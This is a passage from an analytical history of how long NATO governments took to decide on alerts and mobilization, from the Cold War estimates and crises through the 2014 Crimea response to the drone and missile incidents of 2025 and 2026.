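How much evidence governments would have required matters more here than any procedure. The CIA and its partner agencies wrote in 1978 that their first warning, given within a day, "would provide an adequate basis for decisions" on counterpreparations. The judges in 1975 assumed that governments would want about two more weeks of evidence. If the agencies were right, even a four-day crisis left some time to act. In 1984 the Director of Central Intelligence was less sure, and warned that the time available could shrink if policymakers waited for unambiguous proof of the Pact's intentions.

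Other published estimates of decision time are rare, and most works that touch on the subject give no number. Simon (not the Simons who compared the national mobilization plans in 1980) complained in *NATO-Warsaw Pact Force Mobilization*, a 1988 collection, that NATO's procedures for alerting and mobilizing forces had developed little since 1949. He listed political deliberation among the things that took time before American reinforcements could reach Europe. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, NATO assumed that relations would worsen steadily for more than 20 days before a war. Planners also had a category for a rapid transition from peace to war, the "Rapidly Moving Crisis", in which the time needed for decisions was crucial.

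Lussier assumed a delay of at most seven days in a 1988 comparison of the two sides' forces, and this is the closest thing to a competing estimate.

In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Davis (1988) thought it meaningless to talk of a "best-estimate" scenario. In his war games, seemingly small changes in assumptions, including warning and mobilization times, often changed the outcome drastically. He also noticed that NATO tended to rate its own ability to mobilize low-readiness units as poor and the Pact's as good. The 1975 scenario is somewhat tilted in the same way, since it assumes that NATO hesitates and the Pact never does.

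The script favored NATO by having the chance of attack climb from 11 to 98 percent, with the picture getting clearer each week. According to CIA's *Strategic Warning*, the evidence in the last days before an attack has often been no better in the past, and sometimes worse. Suppose the analysts' estimate had stuck at 45 percent, with R still at 4.4. The left side of the rule would have been 1.98 and the right side 2.61, so SACEUR would have rationally kept waiting until the attack.

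## Why governments might wait, and what crises and exercises showed

The 1975 calculation assumed that SACEUR would weigh the evidence sensibly and ask for mobilization once the odds of attack passed a threshold. Richard Betts, an American political scientist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, doubted that politicians would treat a warning so calmly. He followed a 1981 article, *Hedging Against Surprise Attack*, with *Surprise Attack* (1982), a book on the sudden attacks of the mid-twentieth century. In the book he argued that intelligence services had usually given some warning, and that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings.

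### Warned but unconvinced

In 1941 Stalin had plenty of evidence that Germany meant to invade, but he thought he could avert the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts found that the victims of surprise attacks had nearly always suspected something. Meneses, reviewing Betts's *Surprise Attack*, writes that France in 1940 was unsure how the Germans would attack, the Soviet Union in 1941 was unsure when they would, and the United States that December was unsure where the Japanese would strike.

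Much of Betts's book is about Western Europe. According to O'Rourke's 1983 review, *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, Betts thought the dangers of a war there had probably made deterrence solid, and that for the same reason Western leaders would find a Soviet decision to attack almost impossible to believe. Soviet planners could have exploited this disbelief. In one of Betts's scenarios, they stage a revolt in East Germany, send in troops to put it down, and keep the troops moving west. Until the troops reached the border, every government watching would have had an innocent explanation for their movement.

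Mobilizing too often is also dangerous. Meneses notes that even a partial mobilization is expensive, while the attacker can postpone as often as it likes. If the defender mobilizes and no attack comes, nobody can prove whether the alert deterred the enemy or the warning was wrong. The officers in the 1975 study assigned a cost to one false alarm, but a cabinet that had already recalled its reservists twice without an attack would presumably have wanted much better evidence before doing so again. O'Rourke mentions that General Douglas MacArthur's command in the Far East warned Washington of a North Korean attack more than 1,200 times in the year before it came, an average of more than three warnings a day.

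Betts thought it dangerous to assume that a coalition as diverse as NATO would mobilize promptly, completely and together. National governments would make the critical decisions, and because NATO had never gone on full alert, nobody could judge how quickly they would decide. He thought some members were at least as likely to end up neutral in a crisis as Moscow was to start a world war.

O'Rourke also cites a late-1970s NATO study that found absolute readiness would take most of a week after governments authorized mobilization. If that means five days, NATO could not have been fully ready for a two-front attack with three days of warning, however fast its governments decided. If a three-front attack came with seven days of warning, they would have had two days to decide.

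Fear of provocation in Western Europe had a deeper cause, a disagreement with the United States about strategy. *NATO*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, describes the dispute as it stood in 1973. American officials took the strategy of 1967 to mean that NATO should be able to hold out for 90 days without nuclear weapons. The European allies expected to use nuclear weapons within a few days and regarded preparations for a long war as wasteful and possibly provocative. They thought such preparations might lead Moscow to conclude that the West would accept a conventional war, which would weaken the nuclear deterrent. They also estimated that a Pact attack would conquer West Germany in five to seven days. James Schlesinger, the American defense secretary, suspected them of exaggerating the Pact's strength to avoid spending more on their armies.

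A government that held these views had less readiness to lose by waiting to mobilize, so under the 1975 rule it would have wanted a higher chance of attack before acting. It might have waited longer than SACEUR even if it fully believed the warning, which is a different problem from the one Betts described.

Another weakness of his evidence, which he could hardly have avoided, is that it comes from attacks that took place. If a government believed its warning and mobilized, and the enemy then called off the attack, the episode would look like a false alarm. The cases prove that leaders can disbelieve good warnings, but not how often they do.

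### Evidence that most allies could not check

Some disbelief would have been reasonable, because NATO left intelligence to its members and its headquarters had almost no means of collecting or analyzing any. *NATO Intelligence* (Atkeson, 1984) reports that General Bernard Rogers, SACEUR in the early 1980s, said 90 percent of his intelligence came from American sources. The article, published in an American intelligence journal, adds that NATO officials with access to American intelligence were much better informed than colleagues who saw only what members had released to the alliance. SACEUR, an American general, had that access, but many of the ambassadors whose approval he needed presumably did not.

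NATO members planned to share much more intelligence as war approached. Aldrich (2008), in *Intelligence within BAOR and NATO's Northern Army Group*, describes this as a move from famine to feast, and points out that a large amount of unfamiliar material would have reached NATO during a panic. In the early 1960s, much of the alliance would have received some kinds of intelligence, such as the best intercepted communications, only after war had broken out and governments had already made some of the crucial decisions.

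Governments had good reasons to limit the intelligence they shared with NATO. In 1968, while Britain and the United States were considering a better supply of intercepts for NATO's new political headquarters in Brussels, it emerged that NATO's financial controller, a Turkish colonel, was working for Romanian intelligence. The next year the allies discovered that a French clerk at the headquarters had given the Romanians at least 5,000 documents. Britain still set up a cell from GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, but the cell was to supply only intelligence that might affect "a timely decision to release nuclear weapons". NATO's political staff would still not see intercepts regularly in peacetime.

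A minister in Copenhagen or Rome might therefore have had to decide about mobilization from an American summary that left out the sources. Not every Western observer shared the CIA's confidence that the signs would be plain. BRIXMIS, a British military mission whose officers could drive around East Germany fairly freely, saw entire divisions practice leaving their barracks under radio silence. Its members were notably pessimistic about detecting the first stages of a surprise attack with photographs or intercepts. Aldrich found that officers at lower headquarters were more pessimistic about how much warning they would get.

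### Reasons to expect a faster response

The CIA and the other American agencies believed in 1978 that a war in Europe would follow "a crisis of unprecedented severity". Soviet doctrine also assumed a Period of Threat before any major use of force, although Soviet planners recognized that an enemy might cut it short. Ministers who had spent weeks in such a crisis would have believed a warning sooner than ministers called back from a summer holiday. This is a good answer to Betts's worry that leaders would find an attack unthinkable, but a weaker one to his other worries, because a long crisis creates more chances for false alarms and makes each precaution look more threatening to the other side.

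Governments could also have acted before the Council agreed, and the judges in the 1975 study expected those in central Europe to do so. One episode shows that governments would lend power to a commander who asked for it in calm times. On March 14, 1960, General Alfred Ward, the British commander of NATO's Northern Army Group, wrote to the British, West German, Dutch and Belgian defense ministries, which supplied his four corps. In peacetime, much of the Dutch and Belgian corps lay far behind their battle positions. Ward wanted permission to start moving units under the counter-surprise system and to take up his full wartime command as soon as SACEUR declared State Orange, which warned of an attack within 36 hours.

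All four governments hesitated, because full command before a war might have implied authority to open fire. They eventually agreed that the wartime chain of command would take effect with the counter-surprise procedures, partly because the Americans were pressing for enough conventional troops to protect their nuclear units. This was a real concession, but it applied to an emergency a day or so before war, and NATO most needed a decision during a slow build-up.

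Soviet staff officers, for their part, credited NATO with great speed. The 1974 Soviet assessment reported by CIA analysts, which had NATO's first main line in place within two days, gave even shorter times for other steps:

| NATO action | Time in the Soviet assessment |
|---|---|
| Launch nearly 10 percent of tactical nuclear missiles | 5 minutes |
| Launch 80 percent of tactical aircraft | 3 to 3.5 hours |
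| Send naval combat units to sea | 4 hours |
| Move covering ground troops to forward areas | 6 hours |
| Finish laying nuclear mine barriers | 11 hours |

These are times for moving troops and weapons. Unless the Soviet officers thought fifteen cabinets could agree within a few hours, they either left out the political decision or assumed it would already have been made. American analysts suspected some exaggeration, so the assessment is poor evidence of how fast NATO would have been.

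It is better evidence about deterrence. Soviet leaders who believed these figures would not have counted on attacking while NATO was still debating, even if the debate would in fact have lasted a week. But an enemy who expects NATO to be ready in two days has little time to decide what a NATO alert means, and more reason to strike at once if he thinks it means war.

### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Three crises between 1968 and 1981 give some idea of how governments behaved, although none involved an attack on NATO. O'Rourke wrote in 1983 that the alliance had never gone on full alert.

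On the night of August 20, 1968, the Soviet Union and several Pact allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its Communist government's reforms. NATO's headquarters had received little warning, which caused concern there afterward, according to Aldrich. Washington had its own reasons to respond mildly. The Johnson administration had tended to favor cooperation with Moscow over closer ties with its allies, Fojtek writes in *West European Security in the Aftermath of the 1968 Soviet Invasion*.

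Six days after the invasion, on August 27, the Council received a preliminary list of the measures that individual allies had taken or planned against the invading states. On September 9 NATO's Secretary General (1968) sent the ambassadors a more complete version. At this stage the alliance was mostly collecting information on what its members had decided separately. The Defence Planning Committee approved joint measures on November 14, 85 days after the invasion, and the ministers met on November 15 and 16. According to NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1968), they had brought the meeting forward from mid-December because of the crisis.

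The same communiqué set out longer-term measures. Members would improve the manpower, equipment and deployment of their forces, help their reserves mobilize faster, commit some additional units to NATO's commanders, and give more attention to reinforcing the alliance's flanks. None of these measures was urgent, so the 85 days are a poor guide to how long a Reinforced Alert would have taken. The invasion is more worrying as a test of warning, because the Pact had gathered an invasion force next to West Germany and NATO's commanders felt they had hardly seen it coming.

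That autumn, after missing a real attack in August, the allies made the opposite mistake. A low-grade Dutch intelligence report from Warsaw predicted that Soviet troops would invade Romania on November 22. It circulated at high levels in NATO and caused some panic, but no invasion followed. How readily leaders believe a warning seems to depend partly on which mistake they made last. Aldrich writes that the Romanian scare led to another review of NATO's command and control, and the HILEX-3 exercise followed in February 1969.

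### The American alert of October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. An Israeli intelligence officer had predicted Egypt's attack several days earlier, and the government had hesitated over whether to mobilize. NATO officers noticed that their own position was similar. It was worse in one respect, because fifteen governments would have had to consult each other just before a war.

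Late on October 24 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested that Moscow might send troops to the region on its own. Within hours officials in Washington had put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The officials didn't need the Council's approval, because American troops in Europe were under national command in peacetime, but the allies learned of the alert only after the order had gone out, and several complained.

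The allies were already sensitive about consultation. In June Washington and Moscow had signed an agreement to consult each other urgently if there was a risk of nuclear war. The United States had discussed the text with Britain but not with the rest of NATO, and some allies feared that it put talks with the Soviet Union ahead of talks with them. The alert also served American aims in a region where European interests differed. Oil supplied more than 60 percent of Western Europe's energy, and most of that oil came from the Middle East, so European governments had a strong reason to avoid involvement in the war on Israel's side.

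The October alert, which took hours rather than days, is the clearest proof that a government could act without the Council. But it raised the readiness of American forces only, and no other army was any nearer to its positions. If the crisis had spread to Europe, Washington would have had to ask the governments it had just bypassed to mobilize on the basis of American intelligence.

### Poland, 1980 and 1981

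In early December 1980 American intelligence reported that Soviet forces were preparing to enter Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was challenging Communist rule. President Jimmy Carter warned Moscow publicly. NATO's ministers, whose meeting in Brussels that month was already scheduled, declared that an intervention would fundamentally change the international situation and that the allies would have to respond. The United States sent four radar aircraft to West Germany to help watch the border.

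No invasion came. Soviet leaders may have held back because of the warnings or because the Polish government promised to deal with the union itself. Meneses described this difficulty of proving that a warning worked. Just over a year later, on December 13, 1981, the Polish government imposed martial law, which surprised most Western leaders. The allies' foreign ministers held a special session of the Council 29 days later, on January 11, 1982.

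The allies agreed on a strong statement within days of a warning in 1980, when a statement required little of them and a meeting was already scheduled. In 1981, when there was nothing left to prevent, they took four weeks to gather their ministers. The threat to NATO itself did not seem serious enough on either occasion for SACEUR to need hundreds of thousands of reservists, so the allies never faced the decision that the 1975 analysts had tried to time.

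### What the exercises rehearsed

Officials could practice that decision only in exercises. The best known was WINTEX, later WINTEX-CIMEX, a paper exercise in which headquarters and ministries worked through the move from crisis to war. Much of what historians know about the political side concerns requests to use nuclear weapons, which Jeffrey Michaels covers in his history *No Annihilation Without Representation*.

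*No Annihilation Without Representation* recounts how, in the WINTEX-75 exercise, SACEUR and his Atlantic counterpart sent the Defence Planning Committee a few warning messages and requests. The Military Committee, made up of the members' senior officers, gave its views. The Defence Planning Committee then deliberated and passed the result to the Secretary General, who forwarded it to the nuclear powers, the United States and Britain. In London, a mock cabinet read the commanders' messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador.

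The chain worked, but slowly. American officials worried about how long a commander's message took to reach the committee and the capitals, so commanders sent a "Whiskey" message, which warned that a request was on its way, before the "Romeo" message that contained it. This delay is among the most trustworthy findings from these exercises, because the speed of a communications link does not depend on who plays the minister.

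Findings about political will are much weaker. After WINTEX-75, the West German ambassador complained that his country had sent high-level players and others had not, which made him doubt the value of the exercise. American officials who reviewed WINTEX-77 saw a "tendency for players to skip over the complicated procedures and weighty decisions" of taking 15 nations to war at once. Brown and colleagues had estimated that this part would take eight to ten days. An exercise meant to practice nuclear release also has to reach the point of war, so its organizers could hardly let a reluctant cabinet delay it for a week.

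Players learned to write requests that would persuade reluctant leaders. A participant in an earlier exercise, Fallex 68, noticed how much effort staff officers put into making the military situation sound desperate enough for senior leaders to approve a request. In a real war, ministers who suspected this would have discounted the request, which would have given commanders a reason to exaggerate more.

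HILEX-3 came closer to testing the alliance's politics because it involved real ambassadors and a crisis short of war. It could reveal that two documents contradicted each other or that nobody knew whom to call. But when an ambassador approves a mobilization in an exercise, nobody has to leave work and his government does not have to answer for the decision in parliament.

### Who would release nuclear weapons

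The alliance never fully settled who would approve the use of nuclear weapons, and Michaels argues that it left the question vague on purpose. In May 1962 ministers meeting in Athens agreed on guidelines for three situations, but the guidelines contained no procedure for any of them. After a Soviet nuclear attack, allies would have hardly any time to consult. After a large conventional attack, the ministers "anticipated" consultation. In a smaller, more ambiguous attack that NATO could not hold off with conventional forces, the Council would discuss the decision first.

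Commanders had different ideas about how the alliance would decide on using nuclear weapons. General Lauris Norstad, SACEUR until early 1963, thought the Council would decide once the American president had released the weapons to him, though he later suggested he would have gone directly to the countries concerned. When asked during Fallex 66 what he did with requests for nuclear weapons, his successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, said he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

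Secretary General Manlio Brosio tried to clear this up in the summer of 1968. His staff sent governments a questionnaire on who would make the final decision, who could start the consultation, and whether the allies should try to agree on the timing and targets. All except the United States answered. In December the others agreed on some principles. Governments should be able to give their views in the Council or the Defence Planning Committee, but consultation would not aim for unanimity, and the final decision would remain with the nuclear power.

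Britain and Canada suggested letting the allies veto the use of nuclear weapons even after an American president had released them. American officials rejected the idea because an enemy could then paralyze the response by disabling the consulting body. In February 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Brosio that detailed procedures might tempt Moscow to test NATO's cohesion. Five years later Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that consultation was not meant to produce a collective view.

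Not all the smaller allies wanted a veto. In the 1950s Danish officials worried that voters would press their government to refuse if they knew it had a say. West Germany wanted to be consulted about weapons used on or from its soil, but it also wanted a quick decision, since a late one would mean nuclear strikes deep inside the country. For speed, a decision in Washington suited Bonn better than one by a committee of fifteen.

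The allies shortened the decision to use nuclear weapons by dropping the requirement that everyone agree, which they could do because two members owned the weapons. They could not do the same for a Reinforced Alert. The American president could release American warheads even if half the Council objected, but he had no authority to call up Dutch reservists.

Clearer rules might have helped the allies in a war, but Michaels thinks that trying to agree on them would have exposed divisions in peacetime and weakened deterrence. Without clearer rules, the allies were confused about details that were bound to matter. In May 1974 they began to study how to tell an enemy that a nuclear strike would be limited. They disagreed about whether to give notice before or after deciding to strike and whether to do so publicly or secretly, and some feared that any notice would invite the enemy to strike first.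 Officials who reviewed WINTEX-CIMEX 83 noted that the procedures were still "not formalized".

Consulting could itself look like a threat. Early in 1983 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, sent some of its station chiefs instructions for detecting NATO preparations for a nuclear attack. The instructions described the alliance's consultation procedure fairly accurately, and said that NATO attached great importance to starting it as early as possible in a crisis. An ally that asked for an early discussion to restrain Washington might have given Moscow a sign that an attack was coming.

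### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 prompted a real Soviet alert. It rehearsed the change from conventional to nuclear war. No politicians took part, so it provides no evidence of how quickly governments would have decided. It is the best-documented case of an alert, in this instance a simulated one, that worried the other side.

The National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, from a volume of American diplomatic documents, reproduces the 1989 recollections of General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Force in Europe during the exercise. He wrote that the exercise began on the morning of November 3 and moved at once to a simulated State Orange. On the morning of November 5 he read a National Security Agency intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of November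 2, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it at 30 minutes' notice. If the order applied to the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were involved. His analysts thought that one squadron was loading its aircraft for war, with a combination of weapons it had never loaded before.

Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether he should raise the real readiness of his own aircraft. Perroots advised him to keep watching because there was too little evidence to justify an increase.

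On December 2 a second report revealed that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also gone on alert, with preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November. He also found that the American warning system had missed the alert. Soviet air units had secretly stopped flying, and analysts raised a warning condition only around November 9, a week later, when photographs showed armed fighters at a base in East Germany. The CIA's promise of warning within a day applied to a much larger mobilization, so this failure does not refute it. But it does suggest that a limited alert could go unnoticed for some time during a public holiday, when Soviet aircraft would not have been flying much anyway.

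American officials never agreed on how frightened Soviet leaders had been. In May 1984 intelligence analysts wrote that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war, arguing that they would otherwise have alerted more than selected air units. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that the evidence had never supported such a categorical judgment and that the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit it. The diplomatic volume treats the question as unresolved.

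Perroots saw armed enemy aircraft and waited for more evidence, as Betts had feared Western leaders would. If the Soviet Union had been about to attack, NATO would have lost its aircraft on the ground because of the delay. But the Soviet alert was very probably a response to NATO's exercise, and a real American alert on top of the simulated one might have confirmed whatever fears the Soviets had.

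## Ways of shortening the decision, from the 1960s to today

NATO's officers complained about the delay long before anyone tried to calculate it. In its Berlin study of October 1962, now declassified, the Standing Group called for urgent action to remove the "delays and uncertainties" in starting an alert, or at least reduce them considerably. It proposed several remedies, and the allies have since tried others. The remedies differ in how many days they save and in what governments give up for them.

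### Permission in advance

Governments shorten a decision most by making it before the crisis, for example by delegating a measure to SACEUR. In the 1975 scenario, delegating authority for a whole Reinforced Alert would have removed the Council's delay of about eight days, but not the seven days SACEUR took to decide.

To gain this speed, ministers would have let a general decide when their countries' reservists left work, and they would have had to answer in parliament for a false alarm they had not ordered. The general might also have ordered a highly visible measure when diplomats were close to a settlement. These drawbacks help explain why governments mostly kept control of the slow, public steps.

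Lifting a reservation is a smaller step, because SACEUR still needs approval for the alert stage. Once he has it, the measure applies in that country along with the rest. In 1962 the Standing Group asked governments to keep reviewing their reservations. Where they could not lift one, they were to tell the commanders when, or in what circumstances, they would.

How much time such a promise saves depends on the circumstances a government names. In the 1975 script, a government that had promised to lift its reservations once Soviet divisions moved forward would have saved two days at most, because that news soon persuaded the others anyway. Naming the unusual supply movements that appear around day 0 could have saved two weeks, but armies also move supplies before exercises. An enemy who learned the condition could stage it to cause a false alarm, or avoid it until late.

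### Officials on call

The Standing Group also wanted defense ministries and the Council to be able to work around the clock in a crisis, using frequently tested emergency procedures. For measures still under reservation, it wanted a fast route to government approval. These changes leave national sovereignty almost intact, because ministers still decide, and they do not make a false alarm more likely. They shorten only the time officials spend finding people and passing papers.

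Hungary's experience in 2014 gives an idea of how much time prepared measures can save. NATO's first package of precautions during the Ukraine crisis that year reached the Hungarian defense ministry on a Friday. *Experiences in the Application of NCRS Compatible National Crisis Response Measures' System* (Keszely, 2015), an account by a colonel at the ministry, reports that staff needed no more than ten minutes to find the Hungarian counterpart of each measure, because officials had drafted the counterparts years before. A working group of all the ministries met the same day and had final proposals by Monday. Normally, agreeing on a proposal to the government could take weeks or even months.

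The ministries at first resisted the prepared list, fearing that the defense ministry would use it to dictate to them. They accepted it only as a set of samples that they could change or replace at any time. In the crisis none of them changed anything, since nobody wanted to write new measures within hours.

Faster paperwork let Hungary prepare an answer in three days, but Hungarian experts also thought the country should decide when most other members did. If many governments do the same, faster national procedures will not bring the allied decision forward by much.

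### Silence as consent

An ambassador without instructions cannot agree to a text, but under the silence procedure the text is adopted if no ally objects before the deadline. A capital that is slow to send instructions therefore no longer delays the others.

The gain can be large. In the invented example of 15 independent governments, each 95 percent likely to be ready, all were ready only 46 percent of the time. If an unready government keeps quiet instead, and each government has only a 1 percent chance of objecting, the draft passes 86 percent of the time.

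The silence procedure works best for statements, plans and requests for advice. For mobilization it would have saved little time, because silence in Brussels did not give a West German or Dutch minister the legal power to call up reservists. A cabinet that had let a text pass unread would also have struggled to defend it at home. A very short deadline can also cause delay, since a government that has had no time to study a text may object just to get more time.

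### Three governments for Berlin

Another way to save time is to ask fewer governments. From 1959 the United States, Britain and France had a joint staff, code-named LIVE OAK, that planned for a Soviet attempt to cut off West Berlin. West Germany joined the three in agreeing on a response. Under the 1962 plans, the three powers could launch a probe without waiting for a NATO alert or, if time was short, for the other allies.

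This arrangement removed eleven governments from the first decision. They gave up some sovereignty, because a fight on the autobahn that they had not approved could have become a war they had to join. The Standing Group wanted every government to set up a system to keep itself informed of what the four were planning and how it had turned out, but this would not have let the eleven stop what the four were doing.

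A small group was enough for Berlin because three countries could carry out a probe with their own troops. They could not have defended the whole front in West Germany alone, because Belgian and Dutch corps held parts of it.

### Forces already in place

Governments have less to decide in a crisis if the troops are already where they would fight. At the peak of the Cold War, just under three million personnel in Europe were committed to the alliance, according to an essay published by NATO. Stored equipment served the same purpose for the American divisions that would fly over. According to the same essay, 125,000 personnel crossed the Atlantic within ten days in the 1988 REFORGER exercise, though that figure seems high and may include troops already stationed in Europe. The exercise's date was also fixed long in advance, so nobody had to wait for a decision.

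NATO created the Allied Command Europe Mobile Force in 1960 for the alliance's flanks. Governments permanently set aside national units for it, and it was meant to go at short notice to any threatened part of SACEUR's area, to show that an attack on one ally would involve several. Because the force was small, sending it would have looked less like preparation for war than calling up reservists would.

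NATO dissolved the Mobile Force in 2002 and set up the larger NATO Response Force, to which countries lent units for six months at a time. At some points members supplied only 60 percent of what the force needed. When the allies sent it to help after the Pakistan earthquake of 2005, the country leading the force at the time refused to bear the costs, which led to a long political debate about who should pay.

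Forward forces are expensive all year, and the host country has to accept foreign troops in peacetime. But they are already in place even if allied governments doubt or misread a warning. The allies have had multinational battalions in the three Baltic states and Poland since 2017, and they added battalions in four more countries in 2022.

### Why no alert was automatic

Unlike all these remedies, an automatic trigger would require no decision. If a fixed number of Soviet divisions had left their barracks, for example, a Reinforced Alert would have taken effect and reservists would have reported for duty without anyone's approval. NATO never adopted such a rule for mobilization.

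One problem with triggering mobilization automatically is false alarms. Suppose a trigger went off wrongly in one month out of a hundred, which would be a good record for a rule based on troop movements. Over 40 years, it would cause about five needless mobilizations, with a 99 percent chance of at least one. An enemy who knew the rule could also set it off at any time by holding an exercise.

The risk of escalation is a stronger reason against automatic triggers, because if both alliances had had them, each side's alert could have set off the other's. In November 1983 General Perroots judged that the Soviets had armed aircraft in response to a NATO exercise, and a fixed rule would not have allowed for that judgment.

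Automatic mobilization would also have violated Article 5, which lets each member choose what help to give, and in several countries it would have bypassed the cabinet or parliament whose approval the law required. Governments still insist on making these decisions themselves. When ministers were about to widen SACEUR's powers in June 2015, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the alliance had to "reconcile military efficiency with political control", in remarks that the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, reprinted.

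### The system after the Cold War

In September 2005, NATO replaced the NATO Precautionary System with the NATO Crisis Response System. Like the alert stages, the new system was a catalogue of measures that governments had discussed in advance. *Preventive options* were soft steps, such as diplomacy, for the early part of a crisis. *Crisis response measures* were prepared steps for a more acute crisis. *Counter-surprise* measures, which kept their Cold War name, covered an unexpected attack, and *counter-aggression* covered an armed attack on a member. The system also included alert levels for terrorism.

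The allies first used the system in earnest in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. SACEUR could order many of the measures on his own authority, but according to Keszely he asked for the Council's approval every time. His requests went through the Military Committee, which forwarded only a few, and the Council approved all of those. Hungarian officials likewise sent their government every measure in the country's package, although only one needed a decision by the whole government.

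This is the best available evidence on delegated authority, and it is discouraging. Governments had delegated the power in advance, but this saved no time in its first real test because the general did not want to act without political backing. He may have been right, since the allies were trying hard not to provoke Russia. They never formally used the preventive options, although they took many of the same steps, including extra exercises near the eastern border.

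Governments then had to carry out the measures at home. Romania did so within two days, most members took a week to a week and a half, and some took more than two weeks. Some members had never adapted the system to their own laws and had to improvise a procedure. The usual time is close to the eight days that the 1975 analysts estimated for the Council lag, but the two are hard to compare because the 2014 measures were modest and no ally was under attack. Governments were therefore in no great hurry, but they also did not have to mobilize their reserves.

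### Preparing while governments decide

In September 2014 the allies agreed to a Readiness Action Plan, which included a "spearhead" force able to move at very short notice. On June 24, 2015, defense ministers enlarged the NATO Response Force from 13,000 to as many as 40,000 personnel, according to NATO. They also gave SACEUR authority to "alert, stage and prepare" troops so that they would be ready once the political decision came (Stoltenberg 2015, *NATO Speeds Up Military Decision-Making and Approves New Advance Planning*). General Philip Breedlove, then SACEUR, had previously needed to go through a cumbersome approval process just to stage troops, according to Stars and Stripes' *Breedlove granted new command powers for new threats*. He still needed political approval to deploy them.

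The change saves time because a force can now get ready while governments decide, where previously one step followed the other. If a force needs five days to get ready and governments need three to decide (the second figure is invented), the total falls from eight days to five. A report carried by the Atlantic Council put the likely saving at a couple of days, for a force that was normally ready in about five. It also quoted the analyst Jonathan Eyal, who thought the new powers would be meaningless without faster political decisions.

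Governments give up little sovereignty, since they can still refuse to send the force. The greater risk is escalation, because an adversary who sees troops gathering at an airfield cannot know that nobody has approved their departure.

### From the invasion of Ukraine to the regional plans

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council activated NATO's defense plans at SACEUR's request. This gave commanders more freedom to move forces within limits governments had already agreed on. The next day the allies announced they were sending parts of the NATO Response Force to defend members' territory, the first time they had used it for that purpose.

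The decision to activate the plans took hours, but American officials had been warning of an invasion for about three months. Some European governments doubted it until the last days. In the meantime, the allies slightly reinforced their eastern members, and they activated the plans only after the attack on Ukraine had removed the doubt. The delay did NATO no military harm because Ukraine was not a member, but it would have been far more dangerous if the target had been Estonia.

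At their summit in Vilnius in July 2023, the allies approved three regional defense plans, covering the north and the Atlantic, central Europe, and the south. The plans link particular forces to the defense of particular areas. Because these plans already exist, a government cannot block their drafting in a crisis, as three governments did over Turkey in 2003, though it can still object to putting them into effect.

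To supply troops for the plans, the allies agreed in 2022 on a new force model that was to provide more than 100,000 troops within ten days and up to 500,000 within 30. Todd Clawson, in Dodge's collection *The 75th Anniversary of NATO's Founding* (2024), saw a significant gap between this ambition and what Europe could deliver. NATO reports that the model had fully replaced the NATO Response Force by 2024. To move the troops, the allies set up a command at Ulm in Germany, according to NATO's *Allied Command Operations (ACO)*. Simons had asked for a NATO office to manage reinforcements in 1980, so the idea took almost four decades to carry out.

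The NATO Response System replaced the 2005 system in 2024. NATO's *Crisis management* calls it an "agile and adaptable" framework for decisions but describes it only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its measures SACEUR may order on his own authority. NATO does state that it takes no decision on using military force without political authorization.

### Drones and missiles over allied territory

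Since 2025 the system has faced a steady run of small violations. NATO does not need a meeting to respond to an aircraft that crosses the border. It says its air defense forces watch the skies continuously and can intercept intruders. When Russian drones entered Poland on the night of September 9, 2025, allied fighters, some of them Dutch, shot several down before the Council met. Delegated authority worked as intended in this case, where there were only minutes to act and the permitted actions were narrow.

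The Council comes in afterward. Under Article 4 of the treaty, any member that feels threatened can call the others to consult.

| Event | Council met | Days later | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | February 24 | 0 | Defense plans activated the same day |
| Drones over Poland, September 9–10, 2025 | September 10 | 0 | Extra air defense in the east, announced on September 12 |
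| Three Russian jets over Estonia, September 19, 2025 | September 23 | 4 | A joint condemnation and warning |
| Missiles in Poland, November 20, 2026 | November 23 | 3 | A surveillance plane sent; no agreement by December 1 on shooting missiles down over Ukraine |

Poland and Estonia used Article 4 in 2025. On July 27, Laranjeira (2026) reported in *Drones russos invadem espaço aéreo da NATO pelo terceiro dia consecutivo* that Romania was considering it after a third straight day of drone incursions. Sixteen days later, on the morning of August 12, the Council discussed violations in Romania and Poland (NATO, 2026).

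The November case was more serious. The first accounts, such as PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026), reported two missiles and a suspected drone. By December the count was three missiles, which Polish prosecutors traced to a Russian plant. They landed about 35 kilometers from an exercise by European troops preparing for a possible mission in postwar Ukraine. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, called the incident a probable provocation, and Moscow denied responsibility. NATO called a special meeting for November 23, according to a Ukrainian news report, УНН's *НАТО скликає позачергове засідання щодо безпеки Польщі* (2026).

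Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for the emergency meeting instead. According to *Rapporteur* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of reporting by the news outlet Rapporteur, the Secretary General's staff had urged members not to use the article too often, for fear that it would lose its meaning. The officers of 1975 had worried about the harm a false alarm could do at mobilization, whereas NATO's staff saw harm in merely asking for a meeting too often.

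Polish politicians then wanted to shoot down approaching missiles while they were still over Ukraine. That would need a new authority, and Secretary General Mark Rutte said on December 1 that "there is no consensus on this" (ABC News, *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO*, 2026). SACEUR was considering what other equipment to send. Poland's foreign minister argued that shooting at Ukraine's request would count as self-defense, which would let Poland act alone, and an American official said Washington was discussing the idea with the Poles. If they go ahead, a few governments will again have acted before the whole alliance agreed.

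### Could one government still block the rest?

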